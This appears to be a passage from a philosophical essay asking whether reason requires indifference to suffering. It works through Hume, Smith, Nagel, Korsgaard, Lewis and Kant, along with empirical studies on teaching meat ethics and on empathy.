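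In the narrow sense, following nature would rule out digging, ploughing and wearing clothes, because people act in order to change what would otherwise happen. Someone who took nature's course as a model would also have to kill because nature kills. If they refused, they would be using some other standard to choose which parts of nature to copy. Mill added that even if nature's horrors secretly served good ends, that wouldn't make nature a model to follow, because nobody believes that people would serve those ends by committing similar horrors.

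He also saw that belief in providence creates a problem for anyone who wants to relieve suffering. If a kind providence sent diseases and disasters as medicine, then curing a toothache, or even putting up an umbrella, would be impious. He points out that nobody really thinks so. But someone who believed in such a providence might worry that the burned man's pain had a purpose which morphine would frustrate. If nature is indifferent, the visitor can't use that worry as an excuse for not helping.

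The biologist T. H. Huxley reached a similar conclusion about natural selection in *Evolution and Ethics*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1893. He argued that evolution may explain how people came to have kind and cruel tendencies, but it gives no new reason to prefer the kind ones: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." He blamed part of the confusion on the phrase "survival of the fittest". "Fittest" sounds like "best", but if the northern hemisphere froze again, the fittest might be lichens and microscopic algae. Huxley thought ethical progress depended on fighting the natural process that drives evolution rather than imitating it.

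If evolution can't justify cruelty, it can't justify sympathy either, even though it produced sympathy. Near the end of his lecture, Huxley also urged his audience to give up the idea that escape from pain and sorrow is life's proper object, so the lecture isn't a simple plea for compassion.

The Spectator's reviewer, in *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces* (1893), agreed that nature is no model, and wondered whether physical forces can properly set an example at all. That doubt is more fundamental than Huxley's point, because only something that acts can set an example. Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), feared that humanity would get the worst of a fight with the cosmos. He may have been right, but his worry is about who will win, while the visitor is asking what she should do. Andrew Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893), thought Huxley's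 lecture seemed almost a recantation, coming from evolution's great champion.

In his preface to *Evolution & Ethics and Other Essays* (1894), Huxley acknowledged that it seemed paradoxical to call ethical nature both a product of cosmic nature and necessarily its enemy. Mill's distinction removes most of the paradox. Ethics is part of nature in the wide sense but opposes much of what happens in the narrow sense, just as a doctor fights an infection that obeys the same biology as her own body.

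### Deep atheism

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a current version of this outlook, which he calls "deep atheism", in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with abilities as broad as a person's). He finds it above all in Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of such machines. Carlsmith uses "shallow atheism" for the belief that no perfect God exists. Deep atheists also distrust much else, including nature and intelligence itself.

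Carlsmith traces the attitude partly to a rule of thumb about prior probabilities, which are how likely someone should think a claim is before seeing the evidence. If any of a million people could have committed a murder, it would be odd to begin by suspecting one of them in particular. Being good is also a rather particular way for a thing to be, and so is being bad. So if no good mind made the world, the starting guess about any part of it, before seeing any evidence, should be that it is neither.

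He calls this "far from a rigorous argument", and his own example of shaking a box of sand shows why. Shaking will almost never produce a sandcastle, so a good result is very unlikely if only a sandcastle counts as good, but very likely if anything except a sandcastle does. Most arrangements of matter don't suffer, so someone who thinks goodness is simply the absence of suffering should start out optimistic.

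Evidence can quickly overwhelm a prior. Carlsmith notes that most people aren't called Joe, but he is. The evidence about nature includes animals being eaten alive by predators, which he quotes Dawkins describing, but it also includes the humans nature produced who value love and friendship. Grim stories need checking as much as cheerful ones. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which beetles bred for small populations supposedly began eating eggs and larvae. Carlsmith looked at the paper and found that those beetles did this less than the control group, though he allows that Yudkowsky may have meant another paper.

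Deep atheism is therefore advice about what to trust before checking. It doesn't show that what we distrust is harmful, just as refusing an unlabelled tablet doesn't show that the tablet is poison. The advice also has limits, because vigilance takes time and effort, and the mere possibility of danger doesn't justify unlimited amounts of either.

Yudkowsky's distrust of intelligence, as Carlsmith presents it, is based on something like the orthogonality thesis, which Carlsmith links to Hume's view of reason. If the thesis is true, a mind's intelligence alone is no reason to expect it to care about suffering, though it might. Some moral realists, who think that moral claims can be true whatever anyone wants, reply that a good enough reasoner would discover those truths, and a few expect the discovery to change what the reasoner wants.

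## Can reasoning alone move an agent to act?

A discovery can change what someone wants. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man is about to drink what he thinks is gin, but is actually petrol. When he finds out, he no longer wants the drink. But he never wanted to drink petrol, so the discovery only corrected his belief about how to get what he already wanted. It is harder to say whether a discovery could give him a new desire without drawing on any he had before.

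In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise*, David Hume argued that reason alone can never motivate action and can never oppose a passion. By "passion" he meant desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger. He was attacking the popular idea that reason and passion fight for control of a person and that reason ought to win. Mattey, in a commentary with the same title as Hume's section, traces this idea back at least to Plato.

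### Hume's argument

Hume divided reasoning into two kinds. Demonstration, as in arithmetic, concerns abstract relations between ideas. Probable reasoning uses experience to find out what causes what.

Hume expected few people to claim that demonstrative reasoning alone makes anyone act. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. A schoolchild could reach the same total from the same figures without feeling any urge to pay.

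Probable reasoning has more influence, but Hume thought it only directs our impulses. When people expect pleasure or pain from something, they feel drawn to it or repelled by it, and the feeling spreads to whatever they believe would cause or prevent it. If their beliefs about causes change, so do their actions. But the impulse comes from the expected pleasure or pain, and if they cared about neither the cause nor the effect, the link between them wouldn't matter to them. The visitor in the hospital room knows that morphine would stop the burned man's pain. On Hume's view, that knowledge wouldn't move her to act if she cared about neither morphine nor his pain.

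Hume inferred that reason can't hold a passion back either, because only a contrary impulse can resist an impulse. If reason could supply that contrary impulse, it could also move a person when no passion stood in the way, and he had just argued that it can't. In this passage he called reason "the slave of the passions".

Hume also argued that no passion can contradict truth or reason. A belief represents something and is false if the thing is otherwise. A passion, he claimed, represents nothing, so it can't misrepresent anything. When he was angry, he was no more referring to anything than when he was thirsty or more than five feet tall.

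That last argument is the weakest, because people are usually angry *at* someone *about* something, and a nurse who wants the man's pain to stop has a desire about his pain. The argument about causes also has a problem, since the "prospect" of pleasure sounds like a belief. If merely expecting pleasure makes someone want a thing, then a belief has produced a desire. Some scholars, including Rachel Cohon, think Hume accepted this and denied only that the process of reasoning moves people to act. Others think he assumed a standing desire for pleasure. On both readings, people respond to the prospect of pleasure because they are already built to respond to it.

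Hume allowed people to criticise a passion in two ways. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or the person may choose means that won't achieve the end. He insisted that no third kind of error can enter into reasoning about action. In *Reasonable preferences*, their lecture notes on Hume, Moore and Gottlieb quote his example of a man who sees some fruit in the distance, wrongly thinks it will be delicious, and tries to reach it in a way that can't work. Once someone corrects the man, his longing stops without a struggle. Hume thought that, strictly speaking, only the man's judgement had been unreasonable, which is how he reached his notorious remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the world's destruction to a scratched finger.

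A visitor who stayed in her chair because she wrongly thought the cupboard was empty would make one of Hume's two mistakes. The visitor who keeps reading believes nothing false and chooses suitable means to her ends, so her choice is not unreasonable by Hume's test.

People often feel that reason is overruling their desires. A nurse who gets up for the fifth time in a night, tired and cross, may feel that she is obeying her reason against her inclinations. Hume's explanation was that calm desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, can direct what people do with so little commotion that people mistake them for reason. On his account, the nurse's calm desire to help outweighs her violent desire to sleep. Hume called it strength of mind when a person's calm desires regularly prevail over violent ones.

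Hume's appeal to calm desires is plausible, but it makes his theory hard to test. Whenever reason seems to have moved someone, a Humean can say that a calm desire did it. To avoid assuming their conclusion, Humeans need an independent account of what a desire is.

### Direction of fit

According to the modern Humean theory of motivation, belief alone cannot move an agent to act, because nobody acts without a desire and no belief can produce that desire by itself. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, calls this kind of view "pretty standard" in the philosophy of mind and names Michael Smith as its most prominent defender. Smith argued in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) that action requires desire.

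His argument uses the idea of direction of fit, which philosophers usually explain with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the detective writes "butter" but the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his record. If "butter" is on the man's shopping list, changing it to "margarine" would not fix the mistake, because the mistake was in what he bought. A belief is like the record, which should fit the world, and a desire is like the list, which the world should fit.

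Smith turned this into a claim about what each state tends to do. A belief that the man is comfortable tends to disappear when the visitor perceives that he isn't. A desire that he be comfortable tends to survive that perception and to dispose her to make him comfortable. The argument then has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a motivating reason has a goal.
2. Having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit.
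3. A state that the world must fit is a desire.

So whoever has a motivating reason has a desire, along with a belief about how to satisfy it.

This account improves on Hume in two respects. It allows desires to be about things, so Humeans no longer have to accept Hume's claim that anger is no more about anything than being five feet tall is. It also explains calm desires, because it treats a desire as a disposition, which need not feel like anything.

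The definition of the two directions has proved harder to defend. Some desires fade as soon as people see that they haven't got what they want, as when a man loses interest in a job on learning that someone else has it. Some beliefs survive plain evidence against them. Alex Gregory, in *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012), concludes that philosophers should define direction of fit by what ought to happen rather than by what tends to happen. A false belief that survives the evidence would then still count as a belief, because the person ought to give it up. But Smith needed a conclusion about what can cause an action, and a norm about what ought to happen doesn't obviously settle that.

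Another objection is that a single state might be both a belief and a desire. Perhaps believing that the man needs help, in the way a good nurse believes it, already includes a disposition to help him. Philosophers sometimes call such a state a "besire". It involves no contradiction, because the content that must fit the world ("he needs help") differs from the content the world must fit ("I help him"). Smith replied that a person can keep the belief and lose the disposition. A nurse who becomes depressed may go on believing that her patients need help while losing all inclination to help them. Defenders of besires answer that she no longer sees her patients' need in quite the same way, though it is hard to find evidence for this other than her failure to act. In *Humeanism about Motivation*, Smith (2010) treated the claim that belief and desire aren't distinct as the deeper objection to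 the theory.

Philip Pettit complained in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith's argument didn't address the central issue between the two sides. The complaint seems fair, because an opponent of Hume can accept all three steps. If the visitor gets up to fetch the morphine, both sides can agree that she wants to help. They disagree about where that desire came from, and whether she could have reasoned her way to it.

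Smith came to think that she could. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that believing an act is right is, roughly, believing that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational. Someone who believes this but lacks the desire is incoherent by her own standards, so a rational agent would acquire it. In 2024, Smith still held both that Hume was right about the nature of motivation and that some version of moral rationalism is true. The best-known modern defence of Hume therefore leaves open whether the visitor's reasoning could produce concern.

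### Desires that reasoning produces

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that recognising a reason can move someone to act without a prior desire. He distinguished desires that simply come over people, such as hunger, from desires that arise because people recognise a reason. Someone who expects to need Italian in six weeks has a reason to start learning it now. She will want to learn it, but she may want to because she sees that reason. Saying that she wants to learn Italian then means only that the reason has moved her. She need not have the desire first, just as someone who infers "it is raining or snowing" from "it is raining" need not first want to believe the conclusion.

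Nagel thought other people's interests could motivate a person in the same way as that person's own future interests. Michael Huemer argues similarly in *Moral Motivation* that reason sometimes produces moral judgements that can motivate people independently of their desires.

Stephen Darwall's *Impartial Reason* (1983) describes Roberta, who grows up in comfort and knows only vaguely that poverty exists. At university she watches a film about textile workers with lung disease and low wages, whose employers break the law to keep out unions. The film shocks her, and she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall sees no need to assume that she already had a general desire to relieve suffering.

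Neil Sinhababu replies that Roberta's shock at the film shows she already had a desire about other people's suffering. On his account, people who want something are disposed to pursue it, but they also enjoy the thought of getting it, feel bad at the thought of missing it, keep noticing things connected with it, and want it more strongly when they picture it vividly. Roberta shows all of these signs, and a film is the kind of thing that would stir up a desire she had never had occasion to notice. If she had no such desire, it would be hard to explain why the film upset her rather than just informing her.

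In *Précis of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2018) argues that the best explanation of how people act, think and feel is that desire drives all human motivation and practical reasoning. He also argues that reasoning can create a new desire only by combining an existing one with a belief about what would help satisfy it. In *Reflective Efficacy*, Bagnoli (2018) objects that he misunderstands the Kantian view and that his theory can't explain deliberation or an agent's authority over what she does. When a woman decides to stay up with a patient, the decision seems to be something she did, but if one desire was merely stronger than another, it is unclear what part she played.

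Sinhababu's explanation of Roberta seems better than Darwall's, since it accounts for her distress as well as her leafleting. But his evidence is about human beings. Even if he is right about all of them, that doesn't rule out a possible agent that could form a desire simply by recognising a reason.

### Korsgaard's objection

Christine Korsgaard's *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986) argues that doubts about whether reason can move anyone depend entirely on doubts about what reason requires. Hume's text supports this claim. He wrote that reason "is nothing but the discovery of this connexion", meaning the connection between causes and effects. If that is all reason is, it can't supply a new end. But he gave no argument against someone who thinks reason includes further principles, such as one on which another person's agony is a reason to act.

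Humeans may reply that plenty of people understand such principles and remain unmoved. Korsgaard accepts that a reason must be able to move people, but only so far as they are rational. Even ordinary means-end reasoning can fail to move someone. A patient may want to recover, know that he needs an injection, and refuse it because needles terrify him. We wouldn't conclude that he has no reason to have the injection. Similarly, the visitor's lack of response doesn't prove that the man's pain gives her no reason. She may have a reason and not be responding to it.

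This removes one argument against demanding more of practical reason, but it doesn't show that reason demands more. To show that, Korsgaard relies on her own Kantian theory, which needs separate assessment. Humeans also claim the advantage of being able to explain why reasons move people at all, since they tie reasons to desires. Korsgaard denies that their theory is special in this respect. In *What's special about humeanism*, Hubin (1999) argues that the Humean theory does connect reasons with motivation in a way no rival can, though both its supporters and its critics have often misdescribed the connection.

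### Lewis's result

Someone who finds desires mysterious might say that wanting something is just believing it would be good. David Lewis argued in two papers, from 1988 and 1996, that this view conflicts with standard theories of how rational people revise their beliefs.

Suppose the strength of the visitor's desire that the man get morphine always equals her confidence that his getting it would be good. Lewis measured the strength of a desire by how good the person expects things to be if it is fulfilled. Suppose also that the visitor is 0.8 confident that his getting morphine would be good, so her desire has strength 0.8, and that she is 0.5 confident that he will get it.

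If she learned for certain that he would get morphine, her desire would stay at 0.8, because it was already measured on the assumption that he gets it. Her confidence that this would be good must therefore stay at 0.8 too, which means she must treat "he gets morphine" and "his getting it would be good" as independent. So she is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 confident that both are true, and 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.9 confident that at least one is.

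Now she learns only that at least one of them is true. Her confidence that his getting morphine would be good rises to 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89. But her desire stays at 0.8, because it depends on what she expects if he gets morphine. The news doesn't change that expectation, since his getting morphine would already make at least one of the two true. The belief and the desire now differ in strength, so they can't be the same thing.

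The proof assumes that learning something doesn't change how much she values each complete way things could turn out. Philosophers defending Hume's opponents have questioned this assumption and others. Huw Price proposed that desire matches her confidence that morphine would be good *given that he gets it*, which stays at 0.8 throughout the example. Lewis thought this meant that all rational agents must value the same outcomes, a view his proof doesn't refute. Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek pointed out that the proof also depends on how one calculates expected value, and fails on theories that count only what an act would cause.

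Lewis refuted one precise way of reducing desire to belief. He did not show that beliefs never produce desires, so his argument does not refute Nagel's account of learning Italian.

### Paperclips and suffering

Expected utility theory, which economists use to describe rational choice, gives Hume's view a mathematical counterpart. For example, an agent might have to choose between two acts. The first yields 100 paperclips but has a 50% chance of causing 60 units of suffering. The second yields 80 paperclips and no suffering.

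Let the agent's utility be the number of paperclips minus *w* times the amount of suffering, where *w* is the weight the agent gives to suffering. The first act causes an expected 0.5 × 60 = 30 units of suffering, so its expected utility is 100 − 30*w*. The second act has an expected utility of 80 whatever *w* is.

| Weight on suffering (*w*) | First act | Second act | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | First |
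| 1 | 70 | 80 | Second |
| −1 | 130 | 80 | First |

The agent with *w* = 0 is indifferent to suffering, the agent with *w* = 1 wants less of it, and the agent with *w* = −1 wants more. They agree about the number of paperclips and the chance of suffering, and none has made an arithmetic mistake.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated conditions on preferences between gambles that many people regard as requirements of rationality. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles. An agent who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. If A is better than B, then a gamble offering A must be better than the same gamble with B in its place. And if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C must be as good as B. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.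 Conversely, an agent who maximises the expected value of any utility function meets the conditions, as all three agents in the table do.

New information changes what these agents do, as Hume described. If they learn that the chance of suffering is only 10%, the agent with *w* = 1 scores the first act at 94 and switches to it. The indifferent agent still scores it at 100. No evidence about probabilities changes *w*. We also can't infer *w* from the choice alone, since at the original probability an agent with *w* = 0.5 scores the first act at 85 and takes it despite some concern about suffering.

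John Broome has argued that consistency conditions on preferences, such as the ban on circular preferences, rule nothing out unless reason also limits what people may care about. His example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences seem circular. Maurice can deny this by saying that staying at home when he could have climbed is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. If people may draw such distinctions wherever they like, nobody ever violates the ban. Broome concludes that there must be facts about which differences a rational person can care about.

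A Humean can answer that the distinction is legitimate if Maurice really minds being a coward. Even if Broome is right, a rule that forbids caring about trivial differences does not require *w* to be greater than zero. The example therefore shows that an agent can be consistent in this way whether it is concerned, indifferent or cruel. A Kantian can accept every number in the table and say that practical reason involves more than the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

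### What deliberation can still change

Even on a Humean view, argument can influence a person a great deal, as Williams showed in his essay *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He held that an agent has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her existing motives could lead her to do it. This view, called reasons internalism, is about normative reasons, so it goes beyond the Humean theory of motivation, which is about what moves people.

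Williams counted loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluating things among a person's motives, as well as desires. He also thought deliberation involves far more than finding means. New facts can matter, as they did for the man with the petrol. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to work out what would count as one. Someone with two conflicting ends may find a way to satisfy both, or have to decide which matters more to her. Imagination can also give people new desires and destroy old ones by making them realise what something would be like.

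All of this could move the visitor to help the burned man. She might learn that he once pulled her brother out of a river, or remember scalding her own hand. She might notice that she wants to keep thinking of herself as a decent person and also wants to finish her chapter, and that she can't comfortably do both while he groans. Not all of these would make her concerned for him, since she might help only to protect her opinion of herself. The memory of the scald might make her care about him, although a strict Humean would say that it caused a new desire, or revived an old one, without her having *inferred* anything.

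Williams thought that if none of these routes exists, she has no reason to help. He later discussed a man who treats his wife badly and has no motive that deliberation could turn into a reason to treat her better. According to Williams, other people can truthfully call such a man selfish, cruel or brutal, but they can't truthfully say that he has a reason to change and is failing to see it.

Many philosophers find this too generous to the husband. John McDowell replied that a person might come to see a reason through something more like a conversion than an argument, and might then be right that the reason had been there all along. Korsgaard pointed out that Williams's definition doesn't rule out Kant. If everyone who deliberates is committed to some principle of concern for others, sound deliberation could lead everyone, including the visitor, to that concern. Williams accepted that his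 definition allowed for this but didn't believe it was true.

### An experiment with meat

Philosophers rarely get to check whether arguments change behaviour outside the classroom, but *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), by Eric Schwitzgebel, Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer, reports an attempt to do so. Cokelet and Singer expected students who studied the ethics of eating meat to buy less of it. Schwitzgebel, whose earlier research had found that ethics professors behave no better than other professors, expected no detectable difference.

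Researchers divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article by James Rachels arguing that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. These students then discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch an 11-minute video with footage from factory farms. The control group did similar work on charitable giving. The researchers then examined 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students.

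The researchers focused on purchases of at least $4.99 to leave out most snacks and drinks. Before the class, 52% of these purchases contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% in the meat-ethics group and stayed at 52% in the control group. On a later questionnaire, 43% of the meat-ethics students agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group. Few if any students became vegetarians, and the fall seems to have come from many students eating slightly less meat.

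The evidence has weaknesses. Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random, and vegetarians led all the discussions of meat. The researchers also gave students vouchers for a campus restaurant and found no difference between the groups there, though only a third of the students used the vouchers. Opinions predicted purchases only weakly, with a correlation of −0.13 between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and buying meat.

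In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) repeated the experiment with 730 students, most of whom had discussion leaders who ate meat. They showed the film to only about half the students. They compared purchase records for 113 of the students with those of 226 students who hadn't taken the classes. Among students who took the classes, meat fell from 51% to 42% of larger purchases, while it stayed roughly constant in the comparison group. Meat's share of all purchases fell from 30% to 21% among students who saw the film and from 30% to 25% among those who didn't, though the second fall only just reached statistical significance. The film made no detectable difference to students' opinions.

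The 2023 paper also describes an experiment by Jalil and colleagues, who taught economics students about meat's effects on health and the climate. Meat purchases fell from about 58% to 54% and drifted back over the year. In a larger set of more than 100,000 meals, the same team later found a fall of 5.6 percentage points that lasted three years. It is uncertain how well such results generalise. A recent meta-analysis concluded that nobody has found a reliable way to reduce consumption of animal products in general. However, Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, found serious faults in its methods, including its treatment of missing data.

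If the effect is real and argument caused at least some of it, both Hume's opponents and his followers can explain it. An opponent can say that students recognised a reason not to eat meat, and that recognising it changed what they wanted. A Humean can say that most of them already disliked the thought of animals suffering, and that Rachels showed them how eating meat was connected to it. The smaller fall without the film doesn't count against Hume either, since he thought that calm desires also move people.

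Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the teaching may have worked through argument or facts, through emotion, or through social influence, but their experiments don't separate these possibilities. Even an experiment that isolated argument wouldn't settle the philosophical dispute unless it also showed what the students cared about beforehand. Testing Hume's theory requires students who began with no desire, however calm, that bore on the suffering of animals, and nobody asked which students those were.

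## Must a rational agent be indifferent to suffering?

Suppose Hume was right, and the students in California bought less meat only because they already disliked the thought of animals suffering. This can seem to support the requirement claim, that reason demands indifference. If concern comes from feeling rather than reasoning, perhaps a perfectly rational agent would have to get rid of it. People sometimes quote Hume's remark about the scratched finger this way, as if he were describing how a rational person would choose between a scratched finger and the destruction of the world.

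Hume goes on to say that the opposite preference is not contrary to reason either. He could choose his own total ruin to prevent "the least uneasiness" of someone wholly unknown to him. Hume thought that a man with this preference, like one who would let the world end to protect his finger, had not reasoned badly unless he had his facts wrong.

According to the requirement claim, the second man is making an error. Hume's view does not support this, because his argument that no passion can contradict reason applies to both men.

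Hume adds a third case, a man who knowingly prefers his own lesser good to his greater one, and says this preference isn't contrary to reason either. On Hume's view, reason doesn't require the visitor to look after herself any more than it requires her to look after the man in the bed, though people who think of reason as cold usually think of it as prudent.

Hume could condemn a preference even if it was "not contrary to reason." In *Of goodness and benevolence*, a later section of the *Treatise*, he wrote that anger and hatred become the most detested of all vices when they rise to cruelty. He thought this condemnation came from sentiment, so he could call someone a monster without accusing him of a mistake in reasoning.

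### Where a Humean agent's concern comes from

Hume explained much of people's concern for strangers by a mechanism he called sympathy. Hume, in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, compared human minds to strings wound equally tight, so that when one moves, the rest move with it. In the hospital room it would work like this:

1. The visitor hears the man groan and sees him grip the bed rail.
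2. She infers that he is in pain, since nobody perceives another person's pain directly.
3. Her idea of his pain becomes lively.
4. The idea turns into a feeling of the same sort, and she begins to suffer as well.

The second step is ordinary reasoning about causes. The fourth is not an inference, because she doesn't conclude anything when she winces. The process also runs from causes to effects. Hume, writing a century before anaesthetics, said that if he were at one of the more terrible operations, seeing the bandages laid out and the irons heated would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon had begun.

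Sharing someone's pain is not the same as being concerned for them, since the visitor could end her own pain by leaving the room. Hume saw this difficulty, and elsewhere in the *Treatise* he says that weak sympathy with someone's misery tends to produce contempt or dislike, and that only strong sympathy, which extends to the person's wider fortunes, produces tenderness. He also considered benevolence an original instinct, so concern need not come only from sympathy.

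Sympathy is also partial. People feel more for acquaintances than for strangers, and more for those nearby than for those far away. Yet, as Hume observed, they approve of the same qualities in China as in England. He compared moral judgement with eyesight. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces, but nobody says it has become less beautiful, because everyone knows how it would look close up. In the same way, a man may love his diligent servant more than Marcus Brutus, whom he has only read about, without thinking the servant more admirable. He judges both from what Hume called a general point of view, by sympathising with the people around each of them.

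Hume gives a practical reason for this correction. If people judged characters only from their own position, they would constantly contradict one another, and would contradict themselves whenever that position changed. Hume admits that people's feelings don't always follow these general judgements, but he thinks the judgements serve well enough for conversation, sermons and the theatre.

People often say that reason requires them to be impartial but that their passions are partial. Hume thinks this "reason" is itself a calm passion, which people feel when they consider a matter from a distance and mistake for reason. So if someone says she knows by cold reason that a stranger's agony matters as much as her brother's, Hume would say that she is reporting a calm feeling.

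An agent might perform the second step as well as anyone but never the fourth. It would know the man is in pain, but on Hume's account that knowledge alone would not make it want the pain to stop. Concern would have to come from some other source, and so would cruelty or any other motive. If the agent did have concern, perhaps as an original instinct, it would not be making a mistake.

Hume comes close to the third step of the argument, that logic is indifferent to human welfare. He says that judgement and capacity are "indifferent in themselves to the interests of society", and do good or harm according to the passions that direct them. But a benevolent person who reasons well isn't going against the nature of reason, just as a surgeon who saves a patient isn't going against the nature of the knife, which is indifferent in the same sense.

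### From "not required" to "forbidden"

If Hume is right, reason does not require concern for suffering. To conclude that a rational agent must be indifferent to it, we need a further premise, for instance that a rational agent has only the attitudes that reason requires.

That premise rules out far too much. Reason doesn't require the visitor to care how her novel ends, so under that premise she would have to stop caring. On Hume's view, reason also doesn't require her to want to avoid her own pain, stay alive or learn anything. An agent that dropped every such attitude would have no ends left to reason about.

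A defender might reply that concern needs justification but indifference doesn't, because it is only an absence, much as someone needs evidence to believe that the cupboard is empty but not to have no opinion. But beliefs need evidence because they are supposed to fit the world. Desires aren't, so a lack of evidence is no fault in a desire. If the defender insists that desires need reasons too, the man's agony is an obvious candidate for a reason to want it to stop, and the defender would have to show that it isn't one.

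So anyone arguing for the requirement claim has to find a fault in concern itself. Concern might rest on a false belief, conflict with ends every agent must have, or break some other rule of practical reason. It must also be a fault that the visitor's interest in her novel doesn't share. Such an argument is most likely to come from writers who have attacked pity or empathy in the name of reason.

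### Empathy as a bad guide

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom uses "empathy" to mean feeling what one believes another person feels, which is close to what Hume meant by sympathy. Bloom compares it to a spotlight because it picks out one person and leaves the rest in the dark. He also argues that we feel it most easily for people who are attractive or familiar, and that it doesn't reflect how many people are suffering.

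One of his main pieces of evidence is an experiment that Daniel Batson and colleagues published in 1995. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness, who was waiting for a treatment that would make her life more comfortable. They could move her up the waiting list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. About a third of those told to listen objectively moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt.

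Bloom objects that empathy for Sheri made people neglect the other children. That objection makes sense only if the other children's suffering matters to him. His book is subtitled *The Case for Rational Compassion*, and by compassion he means caring about people and wanting them to do well, without necessarily feeling their pain. He cites research by the neuroscientist Tania Singer and her colleagues, in which volunteers who practised sharing other people's distress felt worse when they watched films of suffering, while training in compassion made them feel better. He also accepts Hume's point that reasoning needs a motive to start it.

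Bloom's critics defend empathy. The psychologist Jamil Zaki argues that it need not stay narrow, because people can choose to widen it. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne found in 2011 that people reported less feeling for eight suffering children than for one, but only when they expected to be asked for money. This suggests that people suppress their feelings to avoid the expense. Bloom could reply that a feeling people can suppress for that reason is a poor guide anyway.

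Part of the disagreement is about words, since many psychologists use "empathy" for the warm concern that Bloom calls compassion. The substantive disagreement is about whether people would still care about strangers if they never shared strangers' feelings. If they wouldn't, Bloom's advice would be dangerous, but both sides would agree that the danger is the loss of concern.

### Kant's sage

Immanuel Kant can sound much harsher. In his *Groundwork*, he imagines a philanthropist whose own grief has left him with no sympathy, and who still helps people only because it is his duty. Kant says a person may be "cold and indifferent to the sufferings of others" and still have a far higher worth than someone who is merely good-natured. But the man he praises helps people, unlike the visitor. Kant is explaining when an action shows good character, and Vilhauer, in *Sages, Sympathy, and Suffering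 in Kant’s Theory of Friendship*, notes that Kant does not suggest avoiding sympathy.

The passage closest to the requirement claim is in Kant's *Doctrine of Virtue* (1797). There, he admires the Stoics' wise man, who wants a friend whom he can support through poverty or sickness, but who says "what is it to me?" when he can't rescue him. Kant argues that if a friend is in pain and I can't help, letting his pain infect me through my imagination makes two people suffer instead of one, and that there can't be a duty to increase the ills in the world.

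The argument depends on the sage being unable to help. If the visitor's distress moves her to help, it briefly adds a little suffering but removes a great deal. Kant makes the same exception, according to notes from his 1784 lectures. He says that a person may turn away coldly when nothing can be done, but should help as far as he can, and that ardent wishes for the sufferer's deliverance are not sympathy.

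Even when help is impossible, Kant's point that compassion makes two people suffer instead of one shows only that we have no duty to suffer along with a friend. To conclude that doing so is wrong is again to treat what isn't required as forbidden. Kant could supply the missing premise by saying that people ought not to add to the world's ills without need. But he would then be counting suffering as an ill, whoever has it, and the burned man suffers far more than the visitor.

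Kant also says, in the same few pages, that sympathy is a duty. Cambridge Blog's *Kant on sympathy with the fate of others* (2020) explains that he distinguishes passive receptivity from active participation in other people's fate. He rejects the first as needless and harmful because it spreads like an infectious disease between people living side by side. He thinks everyone should cultivate their natural feelings of pity for the sake of the second. Paytas (2015), in *Rational Beings with Emotional Needs*, highlights Kant's claim that people ought to use such feelings as a means to active and rational benevolence. Kant says that people shouldn't shun sickrooms or debtors' prisons to avoid painful feelings, so he would approve of the visitor's being in the room, but not of her reading.

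Scholars disagree about how much feeling this duty involves. The German word, *Teilnehmung*, can mean sympathy or participation. Fahmy argues in *Active Sympathetic Participation* (2009) that the duty is not simply to have sympathetic feelings, since Kant says that merely sharing someone's sadness or joy is not a duty. Vilhauer replies with a set of lecture notes in which Kant himself gives *Teilnehmung* as the German for "sympathy".

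They also disagree about the sage. Marcia Baron thinks that he can turn off his sympathetic pain when it does no good, that Kant approves of this, and that Kant's ethics needs correcting here. Lara Denis argues that it doesn't, because the "apathy" praised in the sage is freedom from *affect*, Kant's term for feeling that escapes reason's control. Such feeling can stop people from helping well or lead them to help the wrong person. In Barbara Herman's example, a sympathetic onlooker sees someone struggling with a heavy load and ends up helping a thief move his loot. Kant used a separate word, frigidity, for having no feeling for others, and he classed it as a lack of love.

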